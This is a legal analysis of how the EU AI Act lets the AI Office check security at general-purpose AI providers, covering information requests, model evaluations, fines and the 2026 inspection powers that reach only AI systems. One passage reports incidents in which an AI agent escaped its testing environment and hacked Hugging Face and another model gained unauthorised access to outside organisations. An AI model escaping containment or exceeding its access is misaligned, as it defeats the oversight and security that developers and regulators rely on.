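# On-site inspection of general-purpose AI providers in EU law, compared with competition, banking and financial-resilience rules

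## What must AI providers protect, and how can a regulator check it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on AI and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It obliges the companies that develop the most capable AI models to protect those models, and the physical infrastructure that holds them, against theft and attack. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. It can demand documents and test the models, but it has no power to enter a data centre to check how well a company protects a model. By contrast, EU competition officials search company offices without warning, and the European Central Bank sends inspectors into banks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on the IT security of the financial sector, some financial firms must also let testers attack their live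 systems.

### Models, weights and systems

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, repeats a rule of thumb from the Act's preamble that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Nearly all of those parameters are weights, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output is good. The finished weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as files on a disk, with working copies in the memory of the chips that run the model. At two bytes per weight, a billion weights take up two gigabytes, and a trillion take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

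Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, given enough computing power. Copying them costs almost nothing, whereas training a model in the most capable class costs tens of millions of euros, according to the Commission's questions and answers. A safety regulator will worry less about this commercial loss than about the loss of safeguards, many of which sit outside the weights. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice for these models, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, gives examples such as filters on inputs and outputs, or access for vetted users only. A stolen copy has none of these. Other safeguards are part of the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, but further training can weaken them. The Commission makes a similar point about openly published models, whose safeguards users can more easily bypass or remove.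 It also warns that the most advanced models could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Theft is also hard to reverse, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw its model from the market but cannot recall a stolen copy.

An AI system is a product or service built on a model. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with a user interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model provides a system, and may never hold the model's weights. The Act has separate rules for systems and models. The rules for systems depend on the use, so software for sorting job applications faces stricter requirements than a spelling checker. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however it is used. Many large developers provide both and are subject to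 both sets of rules. The distinction determines which enforcement powers the AI Office has.

The security duty covers only models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act presumes a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can add other models with a comparable impact. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but warned that the fixed threshold could catch hundreds of models within a few years.

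### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act does not define physical infrastructure, and Article 55 does not specify what level of protection is adequate. It does not prescribe an encryption standard, security guards or a schedule of tests.

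The paragraphs of the Act's preamble, called recitals, are not binding, but they help courts interpret the articles, which are. The recital on this duty, set out on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, lists the dangers as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as means of protection, and refers to "cyber and physical access controls". Since servers and physical access involve rooms, locks and staff, it would be hard to read the duty as one about software alone.

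The same recital extends protection, "if appropriate", to the model's entire life. This includes the time before release, when a model is already worth stealing, perhaps more than at any later point, because only its developer has it. Article 55 applies to the provider alone, so the provider is responsible for protecting the servers even when a cloud company owns them and controls physical access to them.

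### What the Code of Practice adds

Because the article is general, most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies, governments and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission expects this to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta is not among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. A company that does not sign has the same duty under Article 55 but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

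Under the Code's security commitment, a signatory first sets a "Security Goal", a statement of the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The company decides whether that last group includes foreign intelligence services, based on what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. This decision shapes the security measures that follow, because defences that would stop a criminal gang may not delay a well-funded state for long.

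An appendix then lists measures, including specific ones for weights that the company has not released. The signatory keeps a register of every device and location where these weights are stored, and sets alerts for any copying to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, where appropriate with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Only required staff may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the signatory regularly inspects those sites for unauthorised people or devices. Employees and contractors who could access the weights undergo background checks. The signatory also runs the model in an isolated environment so that the model cannot copy its own weights to the outside.

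The commitment lets a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase the measures in as its models become more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. This exemption also means that the commitment covers less as open models improve. The commitment stops applying to a model when the signatory publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

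The company sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must describe its Security Goal and all its security measures, and explain how the measures meet the goal. It also attaches any available reports from outside security reviewers, so far as confidentiality allows, and may black out only what national security law requires. This is far more than Article 55 expressly requires, and the AI Office can learn a lot from it. But the report is still the company's own description of its defences, and outside reviews do not fully solve that problem because the Code calls for them only where the company's internal expertise is inadequate.

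### Four ways to check a security claim

Suppose a provider reports that it stores its model weights on 400 registered servers in one data centre, always encrypted in storage, in a hall that only thirty people may enter. A regulator can check this claim by reading documents, examining the model or its computing environment remotely, visiting the premises, or having someone attack the defences under controlled conditions.

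Reading the company's documents takes the least effort. The regulator asks for the register of servers, the access rules, the list of thirty names and the latest security review, and compares them. It might find that one of the thirty is a contractor whose contract has ended. Documents are good evidence of what a company has decided and whether its records agree with one another, but the company wrote them, so they don't reliably show how its machines are actually set up.

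In a remote examination, the provider opens a connection so that the regulator's experts can inspect the systems themselves. They could read the storage settings and find, for example, that the weights on a dozen servers are unencrypted even though the provider's policy says they are encrypted. This is direct evidence about software, and for many questions no better evidence exists. However, the experts can see only the machines that the provider has connected to the part of the network open to them. They will not see an unregistered server outside it, or a person who has entered the building with a borrowed badge.

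In an on-site inspection, officials enter the premises, with or without notice, to examine records, equipment and practices and to question staff. An inspector in the server hall can count the machines in the racks and find one that is missing from the register, try a side door, or ask the night technician who else comes in. An unannounced visit shows something closer to ordinary practice, since a provider given two weeks' notice may tidy up first. Inspectors cannot check encryption by looking at the hardware, so those who cannot also log in to the systems will miss much of what matters.

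The last method is a test attack, in which testers with permission use a real intruder's methods to try to steal the weights, or a dummy file in their place. For example, a tester who has obtained an employee's password starts copying the file, to see whether an alarm goes off and whether anyone on the security team acts on it. This shows better than any other method whether locks, software and people work together under pressure. A successful theft proves that the defences have a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because a stronger attacker or one with more time might find it.

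The Code already contains something like each of these four methods. Signatories document their measures, review at least every six months which people and programs can access the model weights, inspect their own sites, and test their defences by attacking them. In each case the company does the checking or hires others to do it. What EU law adds depends on which of the four methods a public authority can use itself.

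### Duties from 2025, powers from 2026

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Article 113 of the Act (amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) applies the chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, from 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers over providers started on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year in between as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

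Since August 2026, a provider that neglects its security has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission needs evidence to justify such a fine. Because the security duty covers servers and access to buildings, some of that evidence is inside the buildings.

### A protected building and no right to enter it

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reported the start of the new powers. The word "inspect" is fair for models, but it could wrongly suggest that officials can enter a data centre. The part of the Act on enforcement against providers of general-purpose models consists of seven articles, 88 to 94, whose titles the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists in *Section 5*. They deal with monitoring, alerts from a panel of scientists,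 requests for documents and information, evaluations of models, corrective measures and the procedural rights of companies, and none is about entering premises. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model as part of an evaluation, but it contains no right of entry either.

The legislators had thought of on-site inspection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in the same month, allows AI Office officials to enter business premises in the Union when they investigate certain AI systems. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model may therefore have to open its European offices to officials who are checking the chatbot. The Act also requires the company to protect the underlying model's physical infrastructure, but it gives the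 officials who enforce that requirement no right to inspect the infrastructure on site.

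## What can the AI Office demand without visiting?

The Commission's main powers over model providers are in four articles of the AI Act. It can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The AI Office does most of this work on the Commission's behalf. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step, and says the formal powers may follow if dialogue is not enough.

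### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up under the Act and any additional information needed to assess compliance. This wording should be broad enough to cover badge records, floor plans, the contract with a cloud company and the report of the last test attack, since all of these bear on whether the provider's security is adequate. But the request goes only to the provider. If a cloud company owns the building and keeps the badge records, the provider has to obtain them, and its contract may not entitle it to them.

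Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the provider, which remains responsible for any mistakes. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send one.

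The information could be a live feed instead of a fixed set of documents. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 has a provision on information that a provider shares in real time or near real time through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. In principle, officials could use such a feed to follow a provider's security alerts as they occur. However, the provision only regulates how the provider transmits the information, so the duty to supply it would have to come from Article 91 or 92.

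### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used Article 91 within a month of acquiring the power. It sent the first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, which contains the security duty.

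Accounts differ on who was asked about what. According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. In *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), an AFP report, the spokesman Thomas Regnier described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright.

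Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that some developers of the most advanced models had received security questions. She said others had not, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv reported the copyright requests to more than 30 companies as a separate exercise. If that is right, probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer on security, which would also fit the small number of providers that the security duty covers.

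Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know whether the laboratories had good cybersecurity and protection of the physical infrastructure for their models, and above all how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Physical security was therefore among the first subjects of enforcement, and the Commission began by asking the companies to describe it.

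The Commission did not name the recipients. According to a Euronews report of 14 October, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about two incidents insufficient. In one, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those of August, so these may be the same letters, but Virkkunen did not name either company as a recipient in the quoted remarks.

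According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer a request, the Commission sends a second one and can fine the company if it does not answer that either. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires the second request, so sending it seems to be the Commission's choice.

### Evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model instead of relying only on the provider's answers. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal warning called a qualified alert. Before starting an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but it does not need the Board's consent.

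For an ordinary check of the security duty, the AI Office must first send the questionnaire, and the answers must leave something unresolved. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, but it is less clear whether weak security alone could satisfy it. The argument is strong where a model could help someone build a weapon and its weights are easy to steal, and much weaker where the provider has merely failed to keep its records up to date.

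The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It will probably need them, since 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe report from before the powers took effect. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to examine an expert's ties to AI providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and to assess the expert's information security. The security check is sensible because an attacker could steal the weights from an expert who receives a copy.

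Under Article 92(3), the Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In the request, the Commission must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn of the fine for refusing.

### Does infrastructure access include the building?

Article 2 of the implementing regulation expands this phrase into a list. The Commission may request API access, internal access, and access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while interacting with the model. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go further. The provider must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation.

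Read broadly, these words could allow an official to enter a data centre. Servers are infrastructure, and Article 2 does not expressly limit access to a remote connection. Some employees can enter the server hall, so entry is arguably one of the levels of access that employees have. A locked door could count as one of the "other" constraints. One purpose of an evaluation is also to check whether the provider meets its obligations under the Act, including the duty to protect physical infrastructure, which is hard to check without seeing the building.

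The narrower reading, that Article 2 covers only technical access, is nevertheless stronger. An implementing act can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it. Article 92(3) grants access to a model by technical means, so access to infrastructure has to be a technical means of reaching or examining the model. The Commission's preamble also supports this reading, since it presents the rules as a way to increase legal certainty and ensure proportionality when the Commission uses its existing power. Article 2 also lets the Commission set minimum requirements for a connection's latency (delay) and throughput (capacity), which would be meaningless for a visit.

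Article 2 has no rules on how officials identify themselves on arrival, whether they may question staff or seal a room, or what happens if they are refused entry. A law that lets officials enter business premises would normally settle these points, because entry interferes with a fundamental right. Article 75a, which dates from the same month, expressly grants a right of entry for certain AI systems. It would be strange if the Commission had obtained a similar right for models through the word "infrastructure".

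If a provider keeps its weights on machines that nobody can reach from outside, the Commission could specify, as a condition of access, that its experts work at a terminal in the provider's offices. The experts would be there only to use the machines and would have no right to enter the server hall, open a rack or interview a technician. If the provider refused to let them in, the Commission could try to fine it but could not force entry. Article 2 binds only the provider, so a cloud company that only hosts the model has no duty under it to admit anyone.

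Infrastructure access is useful even with these limits. With an administrator's account, an expert could see who can open the weight files and whether an attempt to copy them triggers an alert. However, a provider that hosts its models with a cloud company may not have such an account for the lower layers of the infrastructure, in which case it has no employee-level access to those layers to give the expert.

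### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A provider that could read the evaluators' queries might work out what they suspect or adjust the model to pass the test.

But security teams also use logs to detect intruders. If the provider disables logging while outsiders have access to the weights, an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password may go unnoticed. The draft of March 2026, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" such logging. The final text mentions only disabling it and does not specify who monitors the system in the meantime, so the Commission would have to address this in the conditions of each access decision.

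### What respondents said about the draft

The Commission invited comments on the draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a business association based in the Netherlands, objected to the clause on employee-level access as inconsistent because the standard depended on the provider. The objection is reasonable, because a laboratory that lets hundreds of engineers read its weights would owe the Commission more access than one that lets almost nobody read them, although the second may be just as important to check. AI & Partners wanted the clause to refer instead to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

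The association also complained that a provider could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply, and cited the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final regulation keeps the employee clause and requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It lets a provider ask for more time and raise concerns about an expert's independence, but it has no procedure for disputing the scope of access in advance. A provider can still challenge the decision in the EU courts, although doing so does not by itself suspend it.

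The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft. Writing for the institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) said the draft would help the EU scrutinise models and made seven recommendations for making evaluations rigorous and independent. Law firms were more concerned with the burden on their clients. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) highlighted the broad access powers and the short time for replying to preliminary findings. The draft allowed 14 days, which the Commission extended to at least 21 in the final version.

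### Corrective measures

The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page makes it surprisingly awkward for the AI Office to tell a provider to encrypt its model weights, even after learning that the provider keeps them unencrypted on a dozen servers. The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the Union. The provision does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty.

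The Commission can request mitigation measures for a security defect only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. A dozen unencrypted servers might meet that test for a very dangerous model, but the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first. The Office could also raise the defect in a structured dialogue. If the provider then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, but it cannot force the provider to offer them.

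The Commission may also request a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. For these measures, Article 93 requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. On 11 September 2026, Regnier mentioned this possibility "in extreme cases" when answering a question about OpenAI's agents. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents. Losing European customers may persuade a provider to improve poor security, but the measure itself leaves the weights on the same servers with the same physical protection.

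The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and an initial review of the evidence must indicate an infringement. This power covers infringements of the Act generally, so it could include a breach of the security duty. A provider might well dispute its legal basis, because the Act empowers the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how it conducts evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and a power to issue urgent orders does not obviously fall under either.

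### Fines, but no daily penalties

The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching the security duty itself, even if the Commission has not requested any measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the same ceiling of 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros applies to a provider that fails to answer a request for information, gives a misleading answer, ignores a requested measure or denies access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

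Christoph (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent of turnover or 7.5 million euros for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such lower tier. Under Christoph's figures, a provider hiding a serious breach could limit its fine by withholding the cooperation that an investigation depends on. Under the actual text, it risks as large a fine for the refusal as for the breach. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

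These are maximum amounts. The Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take account of commitments made under a code of practice. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply, which can be up to 50 pages long. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to act. Each information request or access request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

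A company may keep refusing a demand after it has been fined, so regulators often use periodic penalty payments, which grow for each day that it refuses. The better view is that the Commission can't impose them on model providers for breaches of the model duties. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting an amount, and the implementing regulation refers to such payments in its rules on time limits. But neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them, and passing references are a weak basis for a penalty.

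*Article 75c*, which the legislators added to the Act in July 2026, expressly allows the AI Office to impose periodic penalty payments on companies it supervises as providers or deployers of certain AI systems. The Office can use these payments to make a company submit to an inspection or answer a request that the Office has ordered by decision. The maximum is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day.

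For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, that would be about 5.5 million euros a day. The maximum fine for refusing access to a model would be 1.2 billion euros, a total the daily payments would take 219 days to reach. The single fine is therefore substantial, but its weakness is that it no longer rises once the Commission has set it. The Commission could presumably send a new request and fine a new refusal, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

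### Why the model chapter has no inspection article

The negotiators of the AI Act did consider on-site inspections, for a different purpose. In autumn 2023, Spain held the presidency of the Council and negotiated with the Parliament on behalf of the national governments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 17 October, contains a Spanish proposal to let national authorities carry out "unannounced remote or on-site inspections" of companies' tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions.

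Three weeks later Spain proposed how to supervise general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties, and could require providers to give it access to the model. By 28 November the draft also included the duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure, in almost its present words, as a second note from the Council of the European Union under the same title shows. In that note the Spanish presidency explained that national market surveillance would continue for AI systems, while models required more centralised oversight and enforcement. Neither note's explanation to the national governments gives a reason for omitting on-site inspection from the powers over models.

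Any reason therefore has to be inferred. Most likely, the two sets of powers have different origins. Market surveillance is the EU's general system for checking products, and its authorities could already inspect sites under a 2019 regulation. The AI Office has the powers of such an authority when it supervises AI systems (Orrick, 2024). The negotiators wrote the chapter on models separately and organised it around access to the model.

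Politics may have contributed to the absence of a right to enter AI companies' offices. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that a technical meeting on 27 November 2023 ended without progress on foundation models because France, Germany and Italy opposed the Spanish approach. A right of entry would not have made agreement easier, but this is a guess about motives, and the presidency's explanations do not mention anyone proposing such a right and then dropping it.

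When the legislators amended the Act in 2026, they explained in the preamble to the amending regulation that the AI Office needs the powers of a market surveillance authority when it supervises AI systems. They added that the Act should specify and limit the Office's powers to conduct on-site inspections and impose periodic penalties. For models, they noted that the Commission already has exclusive competence under Article 88. In explaining the Office's new powers, they gave no reason for confining inspections to systems.

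## Can any EU authority enter an AI company's premises?

Since 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has given the AI Office an express right to enter business premises in the EU, but only when it is checking an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The regulation rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act, which sets out which systems the Office supervises, and added Articles 75a to 75d on the Office's powers and their limits. Data protection and cybersecurity authorities can also enter some companies' premises, under older laws and for their own purposes.

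### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. If a start-up builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally supervises the app. The European Commission's *Article 75* page lists several exceptions, which national authorities supervise even when one company makes both the system and the model. They include systems in products such as medical devices, systems that help run critical infrastructure, and certain systems for courts, police forces and banks.

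The Office also supervises any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, when they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

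It is not clear how much of ChatGPT this designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many people use the chatbot without searching the web. The scope matters for the DSA but makes little difference to inspections under the AI Act, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. The rule on platforms matters more when a platform adds a chatbot that runs on another company's model.

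The AI Office had some right to inspect before the 2026 amendment, because it already had the powers of a market surveillance authority over some AI systems. These powers include unannounced inspections under Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product checks. The 2024 version of Article 75, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, limited them to systems whose provider also made the model. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA, the DSA* warned companies about inspections under the draft AI Act in May 2024. The 2026 amendment extended supervision to more systems and set out the conditions of entry.

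### What inspectors may do

Under Article 75a(4), officials may enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union. They may examine and copy books, data and other records on any medium. They may also ask staff to explain facts or documents, record their answers, and seal rooms and records during the inspection. The Office can bring in outside experts, order the company to give access to the system and explain it, and order it to keep relevant data. If the company has broken the rules, the Office can make it pay the full cost of the supervision.

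An inspection may follow a complaint or a request from a national authority, or the Office may start one on its own initiative. If a national authority makes a reasoned request, the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it will act. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened an online complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. An employee's tip could be especially useful, because inspectors who don't know which team or server to ask about may find little in a large company.

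The officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines and its right to go to the Court of Justice. They must inform the national authority beforehand, but Article 75a does not require them to warn the company. The Office has to notify the company when it formally opens an investigation, which would alert the company before an inspection, but the Office may use its powers before opening one.

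Article 75d gives companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must normally allow a company at least ten working days to comment before adopting any "measure, decision or order" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). An inspection order is a decision, so a company could argue that it was entitled to ten days to comment before an inspection. This argument should fail, because the same regulation provides for unannounced inspections and the rights apply only with the necessary adaptations. The legislators could have avoided the dispute by expressly exempting inspections.

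### Judges, national authorities and penalties

The AI Office must ask a court to authorise entry if national law requires it, and it may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the use of force or other coercion would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do this, the judge may ask why the Office suspects an infringement, how serious it is and how the company is involved. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the inspection decision is lawful.

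If the company obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them and, where appropriate, call the police. The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out the whole inspection on its behalf, under national law. This help may be uneven at first. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the late establishment of national authorities among the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

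A company that refuses an inspection also risks the same maximum fine as a model provider that denies access. The maximum fine for incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information is lower, at 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a false answer could cost less than a refusal. For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the maximum would be 400 million euros for a false answer and 1.2 billion for a refusal.

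The daily penalty payments in Article 75c reduce this advantage. The Office can impose them to make a company give correct and complete answers during an inspection, carry out a corrective measure, keep a binding commitment or comply with a decision finding that it has broken the rules.

### When a cloud company owns the data centre

The officials may enter only premises in the Union "of the operator concerned". That wording clearly covers the Dublin office of an AI company that the Office is investigating. It is harder to apply to a data centre, where one company often owns the building and another owns or rents the machines.

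If an AI company leases a locked room in someone else's data centre in Frankfurt and keeps its own servers there, the room is probably part of its business premises, as a leased office would be. The building's owner might object to inspectors crossing its lobby, but a right to enter the room would mean little if they could not reach it. If the AI company instead rents computing power from a cloud company by the hour, it has no room of its own and may not know which machines it is using. The premises then belong to the cloud company alone. The Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, but hosting a system does not make a company any of these.

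The 2019 regulation is broader. It lets market surveillance authorities enter premises that a company "uses" for its business, whoever owns them. Article 75a also gives the AI Office these general powers, but the Office cannot rely on the wider wording here. Under the preamble to the 2026 regulation, it may not use a general power to get around the limits on a related power specified in the new articles.

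A national authority might have broader powers of entry than the AI Office. When it inspects at the Office's request, it uses its own powers under national law, which must include entry to premises that the company uses. A German authority could therefore argue that it may enter the Frankfurt data centre even if the AI Office may not. The cloud company would answer that its customer uses computers there, not the premises, and that the Office is using the national authority to evade the limits on its own powers. Neither the article nor the preamble settles this. The authority would have a good case if the AI company leased a room in the data centre, but a rather weak one if it rented computing by the hour.

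In the DSA, the legislators did extend inspections to third parties, allowing them at the premises of a platform or search engine "or of another person" with relevant information (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). The Commission could therefore inspect a company that hosts ChatGPT's search function if it suspected a breach of the DSA. However, according to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, information obtained under the DSA may be used to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

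It is also unclear whether the power to inspect covers premises owned by another company in the provider's group. Google, for example, develops models and chatbots and runs its own data centres in Europe, but the subsidiary that owns a data centre may be a different legal person from the provider of the chatbot. Article 75 takes the whole group into account in determining which systems the AI Office supervises, whereas Article 75a refers only to the operator. A court would probably include the subsidiary's premises, since otherwise an American provider could avoid inspection by putting its European offices in a separate company. The opposite reading is arguable, because courts tend to interpret powers of entry narrowly.

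### Which duties could justify an inspection today

An inspection under Article 75a must concern a duty on AI systems. An order to check compliance with the security duty in Article 55 would have no legal basis, because Article 88 places that duty under the separate powers over AI models.

Many duties on systems do not apply yet. The dates in the table come from the amended Act and from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of what would be relevant.

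| Duty on AI systems | Applies from | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation or social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Design documents and internal tests |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | The user interface and decisions about it |
| Mark generated text, images, sound and video so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The marking software and the results of testing it |
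| Prevent sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Filters, trained refusals and responses to reported misuse |
| Meet the high-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, records and cybersecurity |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Mostly a matter for national authorities |

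So the AI Office could order an inspection in December 2026, for example because a company's image generator produces sexual images of real people. The ban applies to a provider that intended this result, or that could foresee it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training as examples. To check these safeguards, inspectors would have to examine how the company trained its model. An inspection that starts with a system can therefore legitimately extend to the model's behaviour, but not to server-room security.

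Article 15, one of the rules for high-risk systems, will require providers to protect those systems against attacks, including attacks on confidentiality, which could cover theft of the model inside the system. From December 2027, an inspector might therefore ask who can copy the weights of a model that a company uses in its own hiring software. These rules have a narrow scope, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. They also won't apply to a system already on the market by then until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. Many systems will be able to meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

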